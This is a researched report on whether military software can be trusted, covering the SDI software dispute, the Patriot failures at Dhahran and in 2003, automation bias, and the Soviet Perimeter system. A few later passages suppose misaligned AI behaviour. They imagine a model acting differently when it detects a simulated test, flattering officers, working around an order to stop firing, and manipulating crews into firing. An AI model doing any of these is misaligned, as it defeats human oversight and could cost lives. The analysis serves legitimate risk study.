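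Parnas included his own field in his criticism. In 1977 two Navy research centres asked him to use the best academic methods to build a second version of an existing real-time aircraft program.

The work was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. It showed that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that.

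### What a proof leaves out

Parnas doubted that mathematical proof could make up for the lack of tests. A program proven to meet its specification should work the first time, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while SDI would need at least 10 million, according to an early Pentagon study. He also argued that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

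Smith, who used the 1960 Moon alarm to make a similar point, gives an example of how a specification can go wrong. A programmer who wants to split a number C into two factors specifies that the program must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and a proof of the program would be sound, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If she rules out 1, the program may answer −1 and −14, because each correction covers only the case that somebody has noticed.

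Smith thought computer scientists should therefore stop calling such a result a proof of "correctness". It shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

The same reasoning applies to simulation, which SDI's supporters proposed as a substitute for real tests. A simulated attack contains only the decoys, failures and enemy tactics that its designers have thought of, so it can show that the program handles those badly but not that the designers have left something out. Realistic tests are meant to reveal such omissions.

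Smith did not think putting a person in charge would solve the problem if that person had the same few seconds to decide. He suggested looking for ways to slow weapons down through treaties.

### The Eastport design

The panel that Parnas had left reported in December 1985. It concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed within several years, but it accepted much of what he had written, including that software of this size would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war. The panel did not expect AI, automatic programming or proofs to be enough on their own. It judged that the contractors' designs would probably fail, because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory costing less than 5 percent of the total.

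Members of the Eastport Study Group disagreed with Parnas that the job had to be so hard. They proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups, each of which would track and shoot at nearby missiles by itself. A battle group would send short summaries to its superiors and still need their authority to fire. This was practical because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals. Neighbouring satellites might have to share measurements every hundredth of a second, but headquarters would need an update only every second or so.

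Such a defence would waste some ammunition, since two satellites might choose the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their own targets during the first minutes of the missiles' flight needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots.

The larger benefit was in testing. The United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once either, but it could test them individually. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, and one missile's failure does not cause another's, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large salvo to succeed. They could make the same calculation from tests of independent battle groups.

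The calculation works only if the groups also fail independently. Suppose every group runs the same program, and the program misreads one in five types of decoy. A group tested against many types will pass 80 percent of the time. But in the war all the groups may meet the one type that the Soviet Union has chosen, and then they will all work or all fail. Tests of single groups would not reveal this risk of common-mode failure.

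The panel partly foresaw the danger. It wanted different suppliers to build different groups, and it suggested having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the results. It also warned that separate teams might make the same mistakes, and asked for experiments to find out how often. Some coordination would remain, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching the same area late in the attack. The panel admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation for that coordination.

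The Eastport design therefore answers Parnas well on deadlines and changing parts, but less well on the unknown enemy. A later version of SDI, called Brilliant Pebbles, took the idea further, with thousands of small satellites that would ram enemy missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation, private estimates put the software at 700,000 lines in total, including 100,000 to 200,000 for the interceptors' computers. Software of that size is far easier to check, but an error that the checks missed would be present in thousands of copies.

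### Scientists who called the problem solvable

Other scientists thought Parnas had underestimated what engineers could do. The AI researcher John McCarthy drafted a reply in July 1985, titled *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985). He argued that no law of computer science prevents a large program from being reliable just because nobody can test it in war. Engineers could simulate conditions harsher than any real attack and prove parts of the program correct. He added that the enemy's decoys would also depend on software that was hard to debug.

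Several of these scientists pointed to the telephone network. McCarthy wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as SDI's would be and more complex, and that it worked when engineers turned it on, although they had never tested it end to end. Solomon Buchsbaum, a physicist and executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, argued that the network had already demonstrated most of what battle management needed. Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on software projects, told the Senate that he saw no reason engineers could not build SDI's software with existing methods.

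The Bell Labs engineers who designed and maintained the telephone network found the comparison less convincing. Adams quotes a letter to Congress in which they reported that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. They were closer to the daily failures than McCarthy or Buchsbaum, so their evidence deserves more weight. Telephone companies can also tolerate failures, because a caller who loses a connection can dial again.

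Parnas's main claim was that nobody would have good grounds before the war for believing the system would work, even if the programmers happened to produce one that would. McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids reliable software of this size, but his argument does not refute that claim.

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the dispute. The office's report, *SDI* (1988), had both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, among its outside advisers. *SDI* found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it fought a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as performance at 10 percent or less of what the designers expected, so a defence built to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The report gave no figure for the probability, saying only that it was large enough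 to take seriously.

SDI's managers replied that the armed forces had fielded other weapons without complete tests, including the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Aegis ship-defence system. The Heritage Foundation accused the critics of a double standard. This argument has some merit, since no government has rehearsed a full nuclear attack. But crews had launched Minuteman missiles individually many times, and a missile in flight depends little on the others. The comparison therefore supports a defence made of independent parts more than it supports SDI in general. The United States never built the full system, so the dispute was never tested in combat.

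### How good a defence had to be

The dispute was partly about SDI's purpose. Parnas took Reagan at his word and assessed a system that would make nuclear missiles useless. As Adams notes, if an enemy fired 10,000 missiles and the defence stopped 99.9 percent of them, ten would still arrive. SDI's managers had a more modest aim, at least for the first stage, which was to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed.

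An imperfect defence might still deter a first strike. A general who must destroy particular missile silos to prevent retaliation cannot count on doing so if he loses a third of his warheads at random. He also knows no more than the Americans do about how well their software will work. That uncertainty can deter him even if the Americans have little confidence in the defence.

Parnas replied in a letter to a computing magazine that a defence is good enough only if its owners know how good it is and that it will not fail catastrophically. His standard is too strict for a system that merely adds to an attacker's doubts, but right for one that leaders intend to rely on, for example by giving up other weapons or taking greater risks in a crisis.

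The case for an imperfect defence depends on what happens when it fails. According to the Heritage Foundation, SDI's weapons could do little harm on the ground, because the interceptors would burn up in the atmosphere and the lasers would be too weak. In most failures the system would not have stopped the missiles, leaving the country no worse protected than before. Software in command of an army can also fail by attacking. A defence that stops 80 percent of warheads is much better than none, but software that misjudges 20 percent of crises may start a war in one of them.

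### Parnas's premises in 2026

The 20 years in Parnas's prediction ended in 2005, and some of his premises would not apply to a learned system that commanded conventional forces today. A land campaign lasts weeks or months, so engineers could correct the software between battles. A government could also try the system in a small operation first, or have it plan alongside a human staff and compare their plans.

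These advantages would disappear when a conventional war was about to turn nuclear. The decisive events might take minutes, and nobody can rehearse them. A simulation would include an enemy leader who feared losing his nuclear weapons, but his behaviour would follow the designers' assumptions. Parnas's premises about testing and repair therefore still hold in the situation that matters most for global catastrophe.

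A learned system might cope better with an unfamiliar enemy than a program with fixed rules, since it can respond to situations that no programmer anticipated. But it learns from past and simulated wars, and an enemy who studies it can look for something those wars did not include. Deadlines matter less for planning a campaign than for shooting down missiles. The problem of changing parts is worse than in 1985. A supplier's update can alter a model's behaviour in every headquarters that uses it, and engineers cannot find the cause by checking which lines of code changed.

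Parnas's point about continuity needs restating for neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI. They calculate largely with continuous functions, so they may look like the well-behaved systems he contrasted with software. But the functions can be so steep that a tiny change to a picture makes the network label a tank as a truck, and an AI commander must finally make a discrete choice, such as whether to attack or wait. Parnas's main practical remedy for ordinary software was to divide it into small parts that a person could understand, but the billions of learned numbers in a large network are not divided into such parts.

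His essay on AI has aged similarly. Developers no longer depend on experts' rules of thumb, and learned systems can pick up patterns that no expert could put into words. But learned systems still need examples, and nobody in 1985 had recordings of decoys the Soviet Union had not yet used. His complaint that nobody could predict how AI programs would behave also applies to learned systems, though for a different reason.

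The 1985 argument that SDI could not be trusted required only ordinary software failure, not software with an aim of its own. This supports the sceptics who see AI command as an old problem on a larger scale. But both sides assumed that the program would behave the same way in a test as in a real attack. The Heritage Foundation counted this as an advantage of simulation, because a computer must treat every simulated attack as real. A misaligned model that could tell simulated attacks from real ones would remove that advantage.

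In comparing computers with soldiers, Smith observed that nobody asks for proof that a soldier is correct. Armies want soldiers to be reliable and to use judgement when an order does not fit the situation. Smith thought the computers of 1985 were nowhere near capable of this. Current models can supply some of that judgement, which would help with the gaps in any specification, but the ability to set aside a bad instruction also lets a system set aside a good one.

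AI has weakened Parnas's point about the size of proofs more than his other points. AI systems now write working programs and machine-checked proofs, so the limit of a few hundred lines is no longer decisive. But a proof still needs a correct statement of what the system should do. To prove an AI commander safe, somebody would have to define mathematically what it means to hold a border without provoking a nuclear power. An AI could draft that definition, but people would still have to judge whether it described the world correctly and matched what the government wanted. A proof about the code that runs a neural network also does not establish what the network will decide.

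Proofs could do more for the simpler software around the commander. The Eastport panel recommended them for weapons release and secure communications, and thought it even more important to keep those parts simple. Engineers might now prove that no launcher will fire without a valid code from an authorised officer. But the officer could still enter the code if the system showed him an attack that was not happening.

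## Patriot missile failures in 1991 and 2003

Unlike SDI, the US Army's smaller Patriot missile defence system has been used in war. Its software contributed to deaths on its own side in both the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers, and six batteries usually make up a battalion. Engineers designed Patriot to move around Europe and shoot down Soviet aircraft. The Army later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles, which fly faster and leave crews less time to think.

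### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. It killed more Americans than any other attack of the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's watchdog, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

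When the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next. It then searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object turned up there, the computer treated it as a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer missed a real missile.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Its tenth of a second was therefore too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so the calculated time fell behind by 0.0034 seconds every hour. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, it was 0.34 seconds behind. GAO worked out how far this moved the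 range gate:

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's figures for the shift correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the final shift would be nearer 575 metres, which would still have put the gate in the wrong place.

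The rounding error alone should have been harmless. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are about 0.34 seconds behind, nearly all of the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud flies two millimetres.

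Skeel, a computer scientist, found out why the error had not cancelled. While adapting the 20-year-old program to fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way to convert the time. They needed to use it in about half a dozen places but missed some of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the prediction included the full 0.34-second error. Parnas had warned that changes to SDI's programs would cause this kind of fault.

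The Army had two weeks' warning of the failure. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long.

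The Army released a correction on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow.

An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. A later GAO report put the figure at 9 percent. If that is roughly right, a battery with an accurate clock would probably have fired and missed.

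### Two allied aircraft, 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But in the other two of their 11 engagements, Patriots shot down allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

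In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes an American F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. AP reported that the F-16's missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. The Patriot did not fire in that incident, so two in 11 is the better measure of its mistakes.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified an object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. It also used "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded question and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

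The Tornado did not answer, and its path fitted the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The crew had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not received the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all the coalition's aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world when the crew faced only Iraq's. The British investigators thought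 that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

American investigators emphasised the Tornado's broken IFF transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed that fault as one of eight contributing factors. Its account is more convincing because, although the fault explains why the Tornado did not identify itself, air-defence systems have to allow for such failures in friendly aircraft.

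After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed in April. Interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare, but a computer in automatic mode fired as soon as it had a ready launcher. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

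Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for a missile in 2003, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). During the false alarm of June 1980, officers had grown suspicious because their screens showed different attacks. In 2003, however, agreement between screens was little evidence of a real missile, because Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could create false missile tracks through their combined pulses.

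Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered missiles, so even a very low error rate could make false alarms a large share of all alarms. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missiles with about 41,000 allied flights. A computer that recognised every missile and mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile would classify about 99.995 percent of flights correctly, but it would still report about two friendly aircraft as missiles for every nine real ones.

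### Why the crews believed the screen

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado. Time pressure, stress and a heavy workload can make the bias worse.

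The Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Kahn and colleagues note, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so the approval requirement did not prevent the error.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. He concluded that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto fully automated". To overrule the computer, a crew member has to notice that a classification looks odd, know how the computer reached it, find other evidence, and act, all within about a minute. Someone who has only practised the firing drill can only press the button. The system is still human-directed, but the person giving the order delays the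 process without exercising any judgement.

Hawley traced the problem to the origins of the automatic mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but then needed it against Scuds, which left too little time for manual control. The mode's apparent success in 1991 led commanders to trust it. Over the next decade, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

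Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper. Investigators read it 12 years later, and one told him that it had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. An Army general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Better training may not be enough. The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reports that crews still make similar mistakes in tests when events depart from the script. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this work, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening at once. His evidence comes from a career spent on one system, and no one has tested whether better-trained crews would have acted differently that night over Kuwait.

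Distrusting an automated system also has risks. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can automate about as much as the Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy trains its sailors to rely on their own judgement. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

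### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought certain technologies make accidents unavoidable, and he called such accidents "normal accidents". These technologies are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Handling the complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while handling the tight coupling requires central control, and no organisation can fully provide both.

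The F/A-18's loss is close to Perrow's model of a normal accident. The false track, the standby order, the ambiguous command and the interceptor's seeker were each manageable alone, but few people would have predicted the combination. Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents.

Other researchers studied "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. They attribute this record to the habits of letting the most experienced person decide regardless of rank, investigating small failures, and staying wary when everything seems to be working. According to Hawley, Patriot units lacked these habits, partly because the Army moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

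Ding looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy software. American military projects have usually followed the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, program and tests in that order. The soldiers who will use the system try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: screens and controls confuse their users, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and faults found in testing remain because it is too late to redesign anything. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway, having already paid for it.

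Ding's theory explains the Tornado's loss better than Perrow's. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but no one corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF system's poor performance had never been permanently fixed, even though many exercises had revealed it.

### Ding's four cases

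Ding tests the theory on three accidents and one success. For the Vincennes, he interviewed Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis in the 1970s for its contractor, RCA. Jaffe had wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, so during a battle sailors had to compare altitude readings from different times in their heads. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Its official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

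Jaffe was remembering an argument he had lost decades earlier, and he acknowledged that his managers had some good reasons, including a crowded screen and the radar's limited precision. The missing indicator may not have caused the error. In one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have been told, correctly, that the American aircraft was descending.

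A GAO report on Aegis tests provides better evidence. It found that crews could work out roughly when the mock attacks would come and from where, which made the tests a poor guide to combat. GAO did its interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

In the Patriot case, Ding relies mainly on Hawley and the Defense Science Board. He accepts that Perrow's theory fits the false missile track and that the crews were inexperienced, but argues that even experts would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

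In the third accident, in 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let sailors at several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the designers had not consulted the Navy's own specialists on such controls. The crew were also exhausted and badly trained on the system, so this case supports the high-reliability explanation almost as well as it supports Ding's.

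His success story is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, which flew out more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds programs in short cycles and keeps asking users what they need. When the rush of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours with help from its users.

This is thin evidence that the method prevents accidents. The evacuation lasted only 17 days, and the program did break down. A mistake might have left an aircraft without tanker fuel and forced it to land in the wrong place, whereas a mistake by a Patriot kills the people it hits. Ding acknowledges the short record and the lower stakes, and he doubts that constant updates would suit nuclear command. His choice of cases also leaves a gap, because the waterfall method was standard and so also produced the software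 that stopped Iraq's missiles in 2003. Showing that it raises the risk would require comparing accident rates under both methods.

Ding also uses Dhahran as an example, but it fits his theory less well than he thinks. Although the programmers misjudged how crews used the Patriot, they changed its software six times during the conflict, and Skeel's account suggests that such a change made the rounding error dangerous. Fast updates can introduce faults as well as remove them. Ding writes that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. But an order to restart every battery twice a day would have prevented it, and a more curious organisation would have worked out that it needed to give one.

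A more recent shootdown supports parts of both accounts. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets for missiles, destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. All four aviators survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know their IFF was failing, and that the Navy then found related software faults in ships across the fleet. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The investigation still held the captain responsible, as Ding would expect, but the Navy also spent over $55 million correcting Aegis.

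People make such mistakes without automated weapons too. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* describes how Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, during the war with Iran. A single Kuwaiti fighter fired on all three by mistake, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*.

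### From Patriot software to AI

Ding concludes that AI will bring new risks, but that military AI will still be software that the same institutions buy and build. He thinks writers on military AI focus too much on what is new, such as faster decisions, and neglect what armed forces could learn from older programs. Unless governments change how they buy software, he expects the same kinds of accidents with AI systems.

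Ding is right about the institutions. A military could install an AI planner at headquarters that has a confusing screen, unrealistic tests behind it and a known fault that nobody has paid to fix. A staff officer who has practised only approving its plans would then be in the same position as the Patriot crews. Ding's remedy would help with all of these problems.

His remedy would help less with misalignment. Regular feedback from officers can show developers that a display is confusing, but it can also teach a learned system to tell officers what they like to hear, which is one of the failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear. A neural network is also harder to repair, because nobody can check it by reading it and repeating the calculation, as GAO did with the Patriot's program.

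### Why the failures stayed local

Each mistaken launch in 2003 destroyed one aircraft, although about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. The batteries shared much of their software, so a common-mode failure was possible. But each failure in 1991 and 2003 also depended on a local condition, such as a clock that had run for 100 hours, a Tornado with a dead transponder, or several radars close together. Even in the worst case, a malfunctioning battery could hit only what was flying within its range.

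Poor communications also limited the damage. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and it wanted better links between air-defence systems. Those links would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would also let one false track appear on every screen at once. If a single AI system built the shared picture and chose the targets, an error in the picture could misdirect every battery.

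Commanders also had time to react. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence. This worked because Iraq launched no more missiles that a Patriot needed to stop. Under a heavy attack, commanders might have had to choose between a defence that sometimes killed their own pilots and no defence at all. A government whose AI system ran most of its forces would face the same choice on a larger scale if it lacked enough trained staff to take over.

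The consequences also depended on whose aircraft were hit, which was partly luck. Britain was never going to retaliate for the Tornado. Iran had more reason to retaliate for its airliner, and it still did not go to war with the United States, but nothing in Aegis ensured that. Ding considers an accident at sea one of the most likely ways for a conflict between the United States and China to begin.

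Finally, the Patriot had no goals of its own. When the Air Force withdrew permission to fire, no battery tried to get around the order. A misaligned system might, and automation bias would make that easier. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired after only a symbol on a screen and a minute's pressure, and a system with the goal of making them fire could have created both.

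## Automatic nuclear retaliation and promises of human control

The Patriot's automatic mode controlled a single battery's missiles. By the mid-1980s, Soviet engineers had designed an automatic mode to control every nuclear missile that survived an American attack. It was part of Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand.

Perimeter addressed the risk that a few missiles aimed at Moscow might kill everyone who could order a nuclear response, since only the top Soviet leadership could release the weapons. Without an order, any surviving launchers would be useless. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document suggesting that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

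### How Perimeter works

Podvig's paper and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited, give the fullest accounts. Both draw on a small number of memoirs, interviews and documents. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. **The leader prepares the system.** In peacetime the command network physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, or on warning of an attack, the leader can issue a "preliminary command" that connects the network. He can also authorise a reserve command post to act if the leadership dies. This command launches nothing, so he might issue it fairly early.
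2. **Sensors look for nuclear explosions.** They register ground shocks and other effects of a nuclear blast on the country's own territory.
3. **The equipment checks for contact with the leadership.** If the leader or the General Staff's main command post still answers, the decision stays there.
4. **The reserve post takes over.** If the sensors have recorded explosions and nobody answers, officers at the reserve post can order a launch with their own codes.
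5. **Command rockets carry the order.** They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

People therefore decide at the start, when the leader issues the preliminary command, and near the end, when officers in a bunker choose whether to launch. Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom those officers would have.

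### Claims of full automation

The best-known claim that Perimeter needed no officers comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. In a December 1992 interview reported in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection done for the Pentagon, he described a working system that would launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. Light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

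Nine months later, a missile designer named Viktor Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and nobody built it. Surikov said Korobushin was the adviser who had recommended rejecting it.

Surikov's version is more convincing. He had little reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and his account fits the Soviet documents Podvig cites. In the 1980s officials discussed switching to an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have described the design as though it were the finished system. The record of his interview is a summary from notes,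 which makes such confusion more likely.

According to the 2001 chapter, one reason for the rejection was that the planners feared they might be unable to stop a countdown to launch. In the original plan, a leader who saw the first signs of an attack could start the countdown, and the command rockets would launch unless he stopped it in time. The order to stop might have had to travel over the same lines that an attack was cutting.

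Russia has confirmed very little about the present system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Sources disagree even about when it started. Ryabikhin gives 1986, while West Hawaii Today (2012), in a column about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, gives 1985. Ryabikhin also repeats a claim that AI software now runs Perimeter, but he calls it unconfirmed.

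### The case for automatic retaliation

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters only attackers who expect it to be carried out. An attacker who can kill the leadership first may hope that the survivors will hesitate, since firing back would no longer save their country. A machine would fire back without delay unless it was programmed otherwise. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) traces this reasoning to Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to two cars driving at each other. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

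Such a system could also make a leader more willing to wait, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on a warning that might be false. Soviet procedures did let leaders wait, but Surikov said in an interview that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond, and preferred to strike first. If Surikov was right, Perimeter did not make these leaders more willing to wait, as it was supposed to.

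It also did little to deter the United States while it was secret. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the Americans.

In 2019 two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build something similar. They worried mainly that new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, a problem they called "attack-time compression". Schwartz and Horowitz list these weapons as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that America might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the system would have "predetermined response decisions" and would detect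 an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces.

The best argument for the proposal is that the responses would be "predetermined," so a president could choose them in advance, with advisers and plenty of time, instead of in a few minutes during an attack. But the president would have to choose without knowing the facts of the actual crisis.

Most of the reaction was critical. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, explained that he and his co-author had picked a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which they published in War on the Rocks five years after the first article, pointed to China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's build-up. It also argued that nobody knows whether America's command system would let a president decide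 accurately in the minutes after a launch.

Automation isn't the only solution to the time problem. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Delegating this authority also makes killing the president less useful to an enemy, and a commander, unlike an automated system, can still reconsider. But a rogue officer might start a war.

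An automatic system would also have to prevent more wars than it caused. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is 1 in 1,000 each year. The system could at most remove that risk, so the country would be no safer if the system had the same chance of launching by mistake. Nobody can measure either probability. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But as Parnas argued about missile-defence software, no realistic test could have shown that a system met such a standard.

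### A danger without a malfunction

Most warnings about Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, concern malfunctions. RAND, for example, treats a false attack warning from the system as one of three possible paths to an accidental nuclear war. An automatic version could also have started a war while working as its designers intended.

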